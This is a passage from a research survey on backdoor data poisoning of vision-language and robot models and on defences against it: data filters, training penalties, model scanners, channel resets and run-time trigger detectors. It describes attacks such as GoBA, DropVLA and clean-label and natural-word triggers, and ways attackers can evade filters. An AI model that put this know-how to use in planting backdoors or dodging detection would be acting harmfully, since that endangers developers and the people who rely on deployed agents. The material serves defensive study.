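Low precision does little harm if the developer deletes everything the filter flags, which here is about 1% of the data. It is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know whether an attack took place or who was responsible. The five poisoned examples that remain after filtering would probably be too few to backdoor the web agent that Boisvert and colleagues attacked, but five poisoned recordings were enough to backdoor the industrial arms.

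Robot data sets are often small enough for people to check. If five of the 432 demonstrations in a LIBERO suite were poisoned, the same filter would flag about five poisoned demonstrations and four clean ones. A person could watch all 432 in under four hours, at half a minute each. The 22,900 episodes in the LeRobot community collection would take about 190 hours at that speed.

Watching the video would not reveal every attack. GoBA's poisoned recordings show a robot ignoring its instruction and picking up the wrong object, which a careful reviewer should notice. DropVLA changes the gripper command, but if the attacker leaves the later images alone, the video still shows the robot holding the object. The reviewer would have to compare the images with the recorded commands to catch the change. SilentDrift's deviations of a few centimetres would be even harder to spot.

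### Clusters and outliers

Two methods from 2018 established the idea of searching a model's internal representations for poisoned examples. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* is based on the observation that a backdoored classifier gives clean and poisoned pictures the same label for different reasons. For example, the classifier recognises a real stop sign by its shape and colour, but a poisoned picture by its trigger. The method trains a network on the suspect data and records the activity in its last hidden layer. It then uses this activity to split the examples with each label into two clusters, one of which should contain the poison.

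*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) looks for the direction in which the representations of a class vary most. If the poisoned examples share a strong trigger, the difference between them and the clean examples may be the largest source of variation. Each example's score is

score(i) = [(R(i) − R̄) · v]²

where R(i) is its representation, R̄ is the class average and v is the direction of greatest variation. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining brought the error rate on triggered pictures to within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data. Researchers still use this approach. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

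Both methods have trouble when the poison is subtle. The clustering algorithm produces two clusters whether or not anyone has poisoned the data, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, and a single-pixel trigger may not separate the examples well. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on 100 poisoned pictures that had correct labels and no visible trigger. The filter was given the class to search and flagged 135 pictures. In most tests, none of those were poisoned, although 135 pictures picked at random would have included about 15 poisoned ones.

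Both methods also compare examples that share a label. Agent data often have no such labels, because a robot's recorded action is a set of numbers that changes at every step.

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter that doesn't need labels. The team studied CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web to give each picture a representation close to that of its caption. Many vision-language models use CLIP to process images. An attacker can backdoor CLIP by poisoning only 0.01% of its training pairs.

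The poisoned pictures turned out to have unusually distant neighbours. To measure this, the filter takes the representations from a trained CLIP model and finds the distance d from each picture to its k-th nearest neighbour. It then compares that distance with the same distance for each of the k neighbours:

score(q) = average of d(q) / d(o) over the neighbours o

If a picture's distance is 0.6 and each neighbour's is 0.2, the picture scores 3. A score well above 1 suggests an outlier. A refined version of the score also adjusts for how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

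Huang and colleagues report high accuracy and say the method can clean CC3M, a data set of about three million captioned pictures, in 15 minutes on four graphics processors. Even before they added any poison, CC3M contained an accidental backdoor, which a popular open model had learned.

In a later test by another team, the same method caught only 4.8% of the poisoned pairs in a patch attack on 100,000 examples from CC3M. It also flagged 4.95% of the clean pairs, so it did no better than chance. The amount of poison may explain why the results differ. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the later test would have had only ten poisoned pairs, and 4.8% of ten is less than one pair, so it must have used many more. When there are enough poisoned pictures, they can become each other's near neighbours and stop looking isolated.

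### Patterns shared by many examples

That later test comes from Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, a different team from BackdoorVLA's. They argue that a filter should look for what an attack needs in order to work. A few poisoned examples can change a model only if they push its parameters in a common direction. In one layer of a network, the agreement between the pushes from two examples is

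g(i) · g(j) = [h(i) · h(j)] × [δ(i) · δ(j)]

Here g is the gradient, h is the input to the layer and δ is the gradient at the layer's output. Poisoned examples with the same target should have similar δ. Their gradients reinforce each other most when their h are similar too, so effective poisoned examples should form a related group in the data, even if each one looks harmless.

TraceGuard searches for such groups before any training on the data, using ready-made image and text encoders:

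1. It finds each example's ten nearest neighbours by image and, separately, by text.
2. It takes six measurements. Most compare the two sets of neighbours, for example by checking whether examples with similar pictures also have similar texts. Others count repeated phrases and test whether deleting a phrase makes a text fit its neighbours better.
3. It combines the measurements into five rankings and counts how many of them place each example in the top 10%.
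4. It chooses one ranking and looks for a cut-off that separates examples with high counts from the rest.
5. It adjusts the suspicious set, for instance by including every example with a phrase that is common in the set but rare elsewhere, and then removes the set.

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on 19 attacks against models that match, describe or answer questions about pictures. They compared it with the CLIP outlier method and with two filters, CLIPScore and VDC, that look for mismatches between a picture and its text. CLIPScore measures how similar the two are, while VDC uses a vision-language model to check whether they agree.

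| Filter | Poisoned examples caught | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| VDC | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| CLIPScore | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| CLIP outlier method | 7.4% | 3.8% |

A simple mismatch test can work better on crude poison than the averages suggest. CLIPScore detected 97% to 100% of the poisoned examples in four of the attacks on CLIP-style models, but none in two attacks that kept each picture and text plausible.

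In 13 of the 19 cases, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time against models trained on data filtered by TraceGuard. Two of the other attacks had hardly worked even without a filter, succeeding in 0.02% and 4.4% of tests. In one case, TraceGuard caught 91% of the poison, but the attack still worked 94% of the time. A separate run of that attack confirmed that the missed examples were responsible, since removing only the poison TraceGuard had caught left a success rate of 79%, while removing all the poison left 1.6%.

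TraceGuard's results also vary greatly with the data set. In the main test of an attack called BadCLIP++, it caught every poisoned example. It removed 5% of the data, including 4.72% of the clean examples, which implies that about 0.3% of the data was poisoned and that about 6% of the removed examples were poisoned. But when Li and colleagues built new data sets to vary the poisoning rate, the filter caught none of the BadCLIP++ examples at any of the four rates they tried below 5%, despite removing 10% of the data each time. So a low poisoning rate alone doesn't defeat the filter, and a developer couldn't know which result to expect.

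The choice of encoder matters just as much. With one CLIP encoder, TraceGuard caught all the BadCLIP++ examples and none from another attack, C². With a different CLIP encoder, it caught 1% of the BadCLIP++ examples and 99.6% of the C² examples.

A developer can't use TraceGuard to determine whether an attack has taken place, because it always removes some examples. When the data contained no poison, it removed 5% to 10% of the examples from single collections and 20% from a mixture of four. It removed 41% of the mixture's CC3M examples but only 6% to 7% of the examples from two other collections, so filtering could remove much of the data from one clean source.

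An attacker who knows about the filter can sometimes avoid it, though this may weaken the attack. Changing both the pictures and the wording of BadCLIP++ cut the filter's recall to 1%, but also cut the unfiltered attack's success from 87% to 8%. For another attack, using two alternative wordings for the target text reduced recall from 100% to 13% without reducing the attack's average success.

### Examples that capture a model's attention

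*Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang et al., 2025) describes a method, Believe Your Eyes (BYE), that finds poisoned examples by examining the backdoored model's own attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each part of its input. When a vision-language model begins to answer a question about a clean picture, its attention is spread over the relevant regions, but if the picture contains a visible patch that the model has learned as a backdoor trigger, its attention concentrates on the patch.

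BYE first fine-tunes a model on the suspect data. It then runs every training example through the model and records how attention is distributed over the picture when the model produces the first word of its answer. The spread is measured by entropy:

H = −Σ A(t) ln A(t)

where A(t) is the share of attention on part t of the picture. LLaVA divides a picture into 576 parts. If its attention is even, the entropy is ln 576, or about 6.4, and if only four parts share the attention equally, it is ln 4, or about 1.4.

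Not every layer of the model reveals the poison. For each layer, BYE fits two bell curves to the entropy scores and keeps the layer if the curves are far enough apart:

separation = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) ≥ 2

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each curve. BYE averages each example's entropy over the selected layers, divides the examples into two groups again, and removes the low-entropy group. The developer then fine-tunes a fresh model on the remaining examples.

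Rong and colleagues tested this on three question-answering data sets and one captioning data set, with 6,218 to 10,000 training examples each. They put a small black square in the centre of 10% of the pictures and gave them all the same answer. In the table, the number before each arrow is the attack success rate without filtering.

| Data | LLaVA: precision, recall | LLaVA: attack success | InternVL: precision, recall | InternVL: attack success |
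|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 98.8%, 94.7% | 97.3% → 0.05% | 92.4%, 97.9% | 97.1% → 9.0% |
| IconQA | 99.9%, 86.4% | 87.9% → 0% | 98.9%, 91.0% | 92.1% → 6.9% |
| Flickr30k (captions) | 95.8%, 80.3% | 82.8% → 1.4% | 95.7%, 82.0% | 76.6% → 12.4% |
| RSVQA (satellite images) | 99.8%, 99.4% | 99.9% → 0% | 99.1%, 99.8% | 99.8% → 7.2% |

Clean performance stayed within about three points of that of the unfiltered models.

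The number of missed examples doesn't reliably predict how well the remaining attack works. With LLaVA on the captioning data, BYE missed about 200 of the 1,000 poisoned examples, yet the attack then worked only 1.4% of the time. The missed examples made up about 2% of the remaining data, which may be too little for a small patch to work. *BackdoorVLM* found that such a patch had no effect on LLaVA at a 1% poisoning rate. With InternVL on the satellite images, BYE missed about two examples, but the attack still worked 7.2% of the time, which the published results don't explain.

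Changing the trigger mainly increased false alarms. On ScienceQA, precision fell to 80.1% with a checkerboard patch and 78.8% with several patches spread across the image. Recall was still 95.8% and 88.6%, and after filtering, the attack succeeded in at most about 1% of tests.

The high precision depends partly on how much of the data is poisoned. In the ScienceQA test with LLaVA, BYE's false-alarm rate was about 0.13%. If that rate and the recall stayed the same but only 0.1% of the data were poisoned, precision would fall from 98.8% to about 43%. It might fall further, because such a small group would barely affect the two curves that BYE fits. The researchers also chose the threshold of 2 by checking results against known poison. With a threshold of 0, precision was 48%, and with a threshold of 3, BYE found no useful layers.

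All these triggers were visible patches. BYE measures attention only within the picture, so it would probably miss a backdoor triggered by a word. It might also miss one triggered by text and a patch together if the model had learned to rely on the text and ignore the patch, as the models in *BackdoorVLM* usually did.

### Poison with correct labels or ordinary words

In clean-label poisoning, every altered example keeps a correct-looking answer, so comparing a picture with its caption reveals no obvious error, whether a person or a mismatch filter does the checking. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to models that describe pictures. It uses an image generator to alter the most important parts of a picture so that the hidden features a model computes from it match some of those it computes from pictures containing the trigger. The picture still looks natural and its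 caption is still right. During training, the model learns to connect those features with the caption, and the trigger later makes it produce the attacker's word.

With 5% of the data poisoned, CBV made four models describe people as dogs in 84% to 88% of captioning tests. Earlier clean-label methods, designed for simpler models, succeeded in only 7% to 15%. Attacks that changed the captions mostly reached 88% to 95%, so keeping the captions correct lowered the success rate fairly little in this comparison. CBV requires more poisoned data than some other attacks, and with 2% of the data poisoned, it succeeded about 60% of the time.

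TraceGuard caught 90% of CBV's poisoned examples, while CLIPScore and VDC each caught about 8%. But in that test the attack worked only 4.4% of the time before filtering, so the 90% figure is weak evidence that TraceGuard would stop the much stronger version that Guo and colleagues report.

Attackers can also use an ordinary word as a trigger. A filter can search for a rare string, but removing every example that contains "flower" would also delete good data. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that used this word against an image search system, in which a user supplies a picture and describes how the result should differ. The word appeared in 116 of 28,225 training examples. Changing the correct result to a picture of Hello Kitty in all 116 made the system rank that picture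 first in 98.6% of searches containing "flower". Changing only 70 reduced the figure to 44.3%, as the toy case predicts for a trigger that also appears in clean examples.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to find poison by measuring the distance between each picture and its text. The distances for clean and poisoned examples largely overlapped, so no cut-off could separate them well. This test used a different data set and a target picture chosen to suit the trigger word, "tank". The same filter might do better against the Hello Kitty picture, which has little to do with flowers. An attacker who wants to avoid mismatch filters therefore has to choose a target that plausibly matches the trigger. A shop promoting one T-shirt to everyone who searches for "T-shirt" would already have such a target.

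### Backdoor or ordinary feature?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can find backdoors without assumptions about what natural data look like or how attackers behave. A trigger is a feature that appears in some training examples and helps to predict their labels, and many legitimate features fit the same description.

In one experiment, researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The poisoned pictures were plausible, since a cat can wear a hat. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". An attacker might not need to alter the data at all. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", whatever else the picture shows.

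*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found patches that act as triggers in models that nobody had poisoned. The accidental backdoor in CC3M is similar. A developer might want to remove such weaknesses whether or not anyone planted them, but an agent also has to respond to some rare signals. For example, a robot that stops when a hand enters its workspace has learned from a few examples that one visual feature should override its instruction, which is also how GoBA works.

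Existing filters rely on assumptions about the poisoned examples, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe how an attacker can break each one. If a filter relies on poisoned examples forming a separate group inside the model, the attacker can design them to blend in with clean examples. If it relies on the trigger being small, the attacker can use a larger object, such as a hat. Some methods rely on the assumption that training on poisoned examples does not improve a model's performance on clean ones, which can fail when the poisoned examples have correct labels.

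They propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with a certain feature when k other examples with that feature are in the training set. For a poisoned example, good performance means giving the attacker's label. The feature's strength is the gain from adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature is strong if adding one example of it helps a model greatly with other examples of it. A picture of a rare dog breed may do this, but one more picture containing grass changes almost nothing. A good trigger should be strong, because the attacker wants a few examples to have a large effect. If some natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason why a filter should then flag the planted one first.

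Their algorithm flags the examples that contain the strongest feature. It has a mathematical guarantee if the assumption holds, and they report that an efficient approximation worked against a range of standard attacks on image classifiers. Measuring strength directly takes a great deal of computation. They trained 100,000 models on random halves of a set of small pictures, 1% of which had a red square, just to illustrate the definition. The algorithm could also flag examples of a robot's legitimate stop signal, which may well be the strongest feature in its training data.

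Information from outside the examples, such as who contributed them, could help to settle cases that the data alone cannot.

### Filters for recorded actions

Published tests of BYE, TraceGuard and the CLIP outlier method cover captions, answers and image search, but not robot movements or sequences of taps. Boisvert and colleagues used guard models to screen agent traces, which record an agent's actions, but the models missed nearly all the directly poisoned examples. One model was better at detecting poison that came through web pages, where the attacker's instructions were written out in the text.

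A robot recording contains the robot's actions as well as images and text. In DropVLA's image-only attack, the instruction fits the scene and only the gripper command is wrong, so TraceGuard's comparison of pictures with texts would find no mismatch. A filter could instead find moments with similar pictures and instructions and compare the recorded movements. It could also check whether the pictures show an open gripper after a command to open it. Unpoisoned demonstrations would cause some false alarms, since two people may move the same cup in different ways.

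Attention could also be a less useful signal in robots. It makes sense for a robot about to grasp a cup to focus on a small part of the image, so low attention entropy might be normal.

A filter for robot data could use the fact that the altered steps come in runs. DropVLA changed about 80 of 52,970 time steps at its lowest poisoning rate. A filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 76 of those steps and 529 clean ones, so only about 13% of the flagged steps would be poisoned. But the 80 altered steps are in only one or two episodes. If the false alarms were spread evenly, a clean episode would have about one flagged step and a poisoned episode would have at least several dozen.

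## Can the backdoor be blocked during training or found in the finished model?

Filtering usually leaves some poisoned examples behind, and a developer who downloads a finished model never sees its training data. Developers can still change how a model trains, inspect or repair its weights, or monitor it while it runs. Most published tests of these defences used triggers in images.

### Penalising answers that never change

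Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, change the fine-tuning of vision-language models so that a backdoor is harder to learn. The developer must control the fine-tuning but doesn't need a clean data set or have to know which examples are poisoned. Training takes about twice the computation because the model processes two versions of every example. Both versions have the same question, but only one has the original picture. For the other, the software picks a random patch of 1% to 5% of the picture and covers it, scrambles it or replaces it with noise.

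The idea is that a normal answer should vary a little between the two versions, because a picture can be described in many ways, while a backdoored model gives the attacker's fixed response to both. The method adds three penalties to the ordinary loss:

L = L(task) + λ₁ L(features) + λ₂ L(similarity) + λ₃ L(entropy)

The λs set the weight of each penalty. L(features) is the squared distance between the model's internal representations of the two versions. This penalty makes it harder for one small region of the picture to dominate those representations. L(similarity) measures how alike the predicted word probabilities are for the two versions, and L(entropy) grows when the model assigns too much probability to a single word.

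In ordinary training, the model lowers its loss on poisoned examples by giving the attacker's response with near certainty. The similarity and entropy penalties add to the loss when the model is that certain, so the total loss is lowest when the link between trigger and response is weaker.

The researchers poisoned 5% of the fine-tuning data with each of six attacks. The table shows attack success for OpenFlamingo, an open model, on a standard captioning test.

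| Attack | Ordinary training | With the penalties |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 98.9% | 48.7% |
| Blended (faint picture over the whole image) | 98.5% | 58.6% |
| LowFrequency (faint, smooth pattern) | 98.9% | 38.7% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 96.7% | 45.8% |
| InputAware (trigger varies with the picture) | 98.1% | 27.1% |
| DualKey (two conditions) | 98.9% | 30.7% |

Two other models gave similar results. The method reduces the danger, but attacks still work in 27% to 59% of tests, which is a serious problem. It also lowered OpenFlamingo's score for agreement with human captions on clean data from 98.9 to 89.4.

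Fang and colleagues call the similarity penalty the core of the method, but in their own breakdown the feature penalty produced most of the reduction in attack success. Against the patch attack, the feature penalty alone lowered the success rate from 98.1% to 65.6%. Adding the similarity penalty lowered it to 53.7%, and adding the entropy penalty as well lowered it to 48.7%.

That matters for agents, which these tests did not include. A robot should reach for a cup the same way whether or not there is an irrelevant mark on the table, so penalising consistent movements could make it perform worse. The feature penalty doesn't have this problem because it rewards the model for ignoring small changes.

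### Scanning a text encoder

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, a scanner that checks finished models for backdoors before they are used. It scans the text encoder, the part of a CLIP-style model that turns a caption into numerical codes. AMDET looks for triggers in text, while most earlier scanners looked for triggers in images.

AMDET relies on a side effect of the backdoor. When the trigger word appears in a sentence, the codes for all the words in the sentence become unusually alike. In a clean encoder, attention concentrates on the marker that opens the sentence. In a backdoored one, it moves to the trigger, whose meaning then swamps the rest. The researchers measure this as the average similarity between every pair of codes:

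similarity = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here x₁ to x_N are the codes for the N tokens in the sentence. With the trigger present, the similarity is typically about 0.8.

The defender doesn't know the trigger and can't try every phrase, since a vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᵏ triggers of length k. AMDET instead searches for an artificial code, which need not match any real word, and inserts it into 4,000 ordinary prompts. It adjusts this code until the codes for the tokens in each prompt become alike and the output moves away from the prompt's meaning. The output must also differ from that of an "anchor", an official or earlier version of the model that the defender assumes is clean.

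Clean models can contain such codes too. Wang and colleagues found one in OpenAI's original CLIP model. To tell these natural backdoors from planted ones, AMDET makes small changes to the code and measures how the search loss changes. The loss forms a smooth bowl around a planted backdoor but is irregular around a natural one.

The defender therefore needs the model's weights, the anchor model and prompts, which can come from public collections or be generated by another AI model. A scan takes about five and a half minutes on one consumer graphics card.

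In tests on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models, AMDET caught 88.9% of the backdoored ones, and 91.9% of the models it flagged were backdoored. The second figure is high partly because half of the tested models had a backdoor. For one attack on CLIP, the results imply that AMDET flagged about 13% of clean models. At that rate, if only one downloaded model in 100 had a backdoor, about 94% of the alarms would be false. On SigLIP, a related model, AMDET raised no false alarms but missed about a fifth of the backdoors.

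The false-alarm rate may be higher still. In separate tests with the same thresholds and number of prompts, only 75.7% of flagged models were backdoored. If half of the tested models were clean, AMDET flagged about 31% of the clean ones.

The attacker in these experiments controls the training loss and plants a fixed trigger that overrides the meaning of any sentence. A backdoor that changes one action in a long task might not be as easy to detect. AMDET also doesn't apply directly to robot models such as OpenVLA, which read their instructions with a language model instead of a CLIP-style text encoder.

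### Resetting fragile channels

A developer could also repair a suspect model without first proving that it has a backdoor. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called Perturb-Select-Restore, which works on the connector between the image encoder and the language model.

The researchers noticed that small changes to the connector's weights harm a backdoored model more than a clean one, even on clean pictures. They use this fragility to choose which of the connector's output channels to reset:

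1. **Perturb:** Each channel's output is multiplied by θ(1 + δ), where θ is a score that starts at 1. The method searches for the values of δ, within 1.6% of zero, that do the most harm on clean examples.
2. **Select:** It then adjusts the scores to limit that harm, repeating both steps many times. The most fragile channels should end up with the lowest scores, and the method selects the lowest 30% in each layer.
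3. **Restore:** It gives the selected channels back the weights they had before fine-tuning.

The defender needs the suspect model's weights, the original pre-trained weights and 256 clean examples of the task. The original model must be clean, because if the backdoor came with it, as in INFUSE, resetting the weights would restore the backdoor.

Liu and colleagues tested the repair against six attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, in both captioning and question answering. It reduced attack success rates from 90.6–99.9% to at most 1.7%. Captioning scores started at about 120 and fell by at most 5 points. Question-answering accuracy fell by at most 2 points, except in one case where the attack had already badly damaged the model and the repair lowered accuracy from 41.6% to 26.6%.

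Choosing the right channels matters more for some models than for others. On LLaVA, resetting the same number of channels at random cut the success rate of a patch attack on captioning from 99.4% to 0.7%, about as well as the full method did. On Qwen3-VL, whose connector has several separate modules, the same attack still worked 53.5% of the time after random resetting, compared with 0.9% after the full method. Resetting every channel removed the backdoor from Qwen3-VL completely, but the captioning score dropped to 68.8 because the model also lost what it had learned in fine-tuning.

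The same experiments add to the evidence that further training on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors. On LLaVA, it completely removed a backdoor triggered by a picture blended over the whole image, but the patch attack still worked 99.4% of the time.

All six attacks used image triggers and changed only the connector, not the image encoder or language model. Robot attacks often change other parts of the model. In BadVLA, for instance, the backdoor is in the vision part. Resetting the connector might do little there, and nobody has reported trying it on a robot model.

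### Painting over the trigger

A run-time defence checks what the agent sees while it works. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to find the trigger in the camera image and paint over it before the robot acts. The defender needs access to the model's internal activity and a small set of trigger-free runs, but doesn't have to retrain anything.

TrustVLA first estimates how uncertain the model is about each part of the image:

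uncertainty = V / (E + 2V)

V is the size of the model's vocabulary, and E is the total evidence for all the tokens in it, calculated from the model's internal scores. Uncertainty varies from place to place in a normal scene but becomes nearly uniform when the trigger is in view. TrustVLA combines this sign with others, such as how evidence builds up from layer to layer, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold set on the trigger-free runs.

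After an alarm, the software looks for small regions that receive relatively more attention in the model's later layers. It covers each candidate in turn and checks whether the alarm score returns to normal. If it does, the software fills in that region from its surroundings and gives the edited image to the robot. The region can cover only about 6% of the image. If no region passes the test, the software reports a problem instead of choosing one anyway.

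Fu and colleagues tested TrustVLA on OpenVLA against BadVLA and INFUSE, two attacks that require control of training. It detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs for BadVLA and all 2,000 for INFUSE, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for either. The robot failed every triggered task without the defence but completed 84% to 98% of them with it, and its success on clean tasks fell by at most 1.2 percentage points. Compressing the images or adding random noise left both attacks fully effective.

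Calibration requires enough clean runs to establish what is normal. In a smaller test on stored measurements, the false-alarm rate fell from 17.2% with five clean samples to 2.5% with 40.

On a real arm running a BadVLA-poisoned π0.5, with a purple block as the trigger, the defence restored most of the lost performance:

| Task | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
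| Put strawberries in a bowl | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Place and stack blocks | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, describe a similar defence called Bera, and the two papers share several authors. Bera compares the code b for each part of the image with codes from successful clean runs:

distance = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ)

Here μ is the average clean code and Σ describes how clean codes vary. If a part of the image has an unusually large distance and also receives unusual attention in the later layers, Bera masks that part and a separate image model redraws it. The defender has to fine-tune the image model on pictures from the robot's own tasks, but does not change the robot model.

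The researchers tested Bera on real robots with two robot models and four tasks, such as lifting a cube and shaking hands. The trigger was a checkerboard that filled 10% of the view, and the attacker had poisoned 30% of the data. Bera cut attack success from 90–97% to 3–13%. Success on clean tasks fell by at most one trial in 30.

Stopping the attack didn't always restore the proper behaviour. The DexGraspVLA model completed its original task in 74% of triggered trials on average. Li and colleagues found that a red bottle cap was harder to defend against than the checkerboard, because it looked like it belonged in the scene. They do not report how often Bera alters images that contain no trigger.

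### Detecting an ordinary object

That weakness matters because attacks such as GoBA use everyday objects as triggers. *TMT* introduces a detector of the same name and compares it with ten others, including TrustVLA, on a wider set of attacks. The researchers fitted each detector to trigger-free runs from three of LIBERO's long tasks and tested it on other tasks from the same suite. They counted a trigger-free run as a false alarm if the detector raised at least one alarm during it.

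| Attack on OpenVLA-OFT | TMT: detected | TMT: false alarms | TrustVLA: detected | TrustVLA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.6% | 18.0% | 50.9% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

TrustVLA's near-perfect results therefore don't carry over to GoBA or DropVLA, the two attacks in the table that work by poisoning demonstrations. The TMT paper had to adapt TrustVLA to its set-up, which may have put TrustVLA at a disadvantage, but the adapted version still detected every BadVLA run. BadVLA is probably an easy case, because its training deliberately separates the model's internal representations of triggered and ordinary images. GoBA, by contrast, makes the robot move in a normal-looking way towards the wrong goal.

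TMT needs access to the model's internal activity and trusted runs without a trigger, but no clean copy of the model. It makes two checks each time the model chooses its next movements. One looks at whether the codes entering the model resemble those from clean runs, given what came just before. The other predicts how the codes H should change from one layer to the next:

change = (H(next layer) − H(this layer)) / σ

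where σ is the typical size of the change at that layer. An unusually large prediction error raises an alarm, as does an unusual set of input codes.

Either check alone detected every BadVLA run, even on new tasks. Against GoBA and DropVLA, the input check worked well only on familiar tasks. It detected 95.4% of GoBA runs when the researchers fitted it to clean runs from every task, but 0.6% on new tasks, where the layer check made almost all the detections. For the layer check, TMT monitors one pair of neighbouring layers, which it chooses only after the input check has flagged a suspicious run on a familiar task. The layer check's results on new tasks therefore assume that the trigger has already appeared at least once.

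An alarm can also come too late. In the DropVLA runs that TMT detected, the alarm came on average 5.7 decisions after the trigger appeared. Xu and colleagues' original attack opened the gripper within 0.05 seconds, so the robot might already have dropped the object. For GoBA the average delay was 0.3 decisions, which would leave time to stop the arm before it reached the box. But with a false-alarm rate of 8.6%, a robot that does 100 tasks a day would stop about nine times a day for no reason.

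TMT did considerably better when fitted to clean runs from every task, detecting 95.4% of GoBA runs and all the BadVLA and DropVLA runs, with false alarms in 0.6% to 1.6% of clean runs. This suggests that run-time detection suits a factory robot with a fixed list of tasks better than a home robot that keeps getting new ones.

On a real robot arm, TMT detected every GoBA run in two new tasks without a false alarm. An older anomaly detector that used only the robot's own state, such as its joint positions, did the same, so the test was probably not demanding.

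### Repair once the trigger is known

*TMT* also describes a way to remove a backdoor from a robot model without a clean copy. The backdoored model acts as its own teacher. The researchers freeze one copy, π, and train another, π′, to do what the frozen copy does when there is no trigger:

loss = ‖π′(o) − π(o)‖² + ‖π′(o′) − π(o)‖²

Here o is an ordinary observation and o′ is the same scene with the trigger added. The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second trains the model to behave normally when the trigger is present.

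For all three attacks, this training raised the robot's success rate with the trigger present from less than 1% to between 92% and 96%. Its success rate without the trigger changed by no more than 2.2 percentage points. But the defender needs examples of o′, so the method can help only after someone has identified the trigger.

### What happens when the trigger includes text

Few of these defences have been tested against text triggers. AMDET was tested only on text triggers, but in encoders, not agents. Perturb-Select-Restore, TrustVLA and Bera were tested only on visual triggers. Painting over part of an image can't remove a trigger word from the instruction.

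Two sets of tests included a trigger that combined text and image. Fang and colleagues included DualKey among the six attacks they tested, but their random patches changed only the image, and they say that more complex combinations of text and image need further testing. In the TMT experiments, the DropVLA trigger was the word "carefully" plus a red dot. Earlier results showed that DropVLA's combined backdoor depended almost entirely on the visual mark, so TMT may have detected only the effect of the dot. Its 73.6% detection rate is therefore weak evidence that it would detect a backdoor that depends on the word.

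Another approach is to change the input and see whether the output changes. STRIP, an older detector, perturbs an input several times and treats unusually steady predictions as a sign of a backdoor. A test presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 does something similar for text. It perturbs the wording and flags answers that stay unnaturally stable.

This approach is hard to use on robots because a clean model can also be very stable. A detector that relied on stability would falsely flag the policy in *LIBERO-PRO* that largely ignored its instruction. STRIP also did poorly on robots in the *TMT* comparison. It usually gave triggered GoBA runs more suspicious scores than clean ones, but on new tasks its alarm threshold caught only 4% of the triggered runs. It was also too slow for the real robot arm, since the model has to process several versions of every image.

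AttackVLA provides the clearest test of defences against a combined trigger on a robot. It tested three simple defences against BackdoorVLA, an attack triggered by a phrase and an object together. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 75.35% of trials on average, the same as OpenVLA's average in the main results.

| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 75.35% |
| Image smoothing | 75.63% |
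| Language-model judge | 54.67% |
| Protective prompt | 0% |

Image smoothing made no real difference, which is unsurprising because half of the trigger is text and the other half is an object that remains visible in a slightly blurred picture. The language-model judge helped somewhat, but the attack still succeeded more than half of the time. The protective prompt stopped every attack, but it also reduced the robot's success on clean tasks to 0%. The extra text probably made the input so different from the training data that the model could no longer do anything useful, so the absence of successful attacks is not evidence that the prompt countered the backdoor.

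All the results in this section could also get worse over time, because attackers who know how a detector works can adapt to it.

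## Has this happened outside the laboratory, and what guards the data supply?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker planting a backdoor in a deployed agent by poisoning its training data, whether the trigger was text, an image or both. But attackers have targeted the software around agents, and reports of those attacks also use the words "poisoned" and "backdoor".

### What attackers have actually done

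In *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, Kovacs (2026) reports that two releases of Microsoft's software for building agents contained code that stole login credentials whenever Python started. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses a fake add-on for a code editor, whose "backdoor" was a lasting way to log in to the victim's computer. Both attacks were real, but neither changed what a model had learned.

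Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a different threat, in which an attacker hides malware in a model file so that merely loading the model runs the attacker's code. Malware scanners can look for such code, but they can't find a backdoor learned in training because it is just part of the model's weights.

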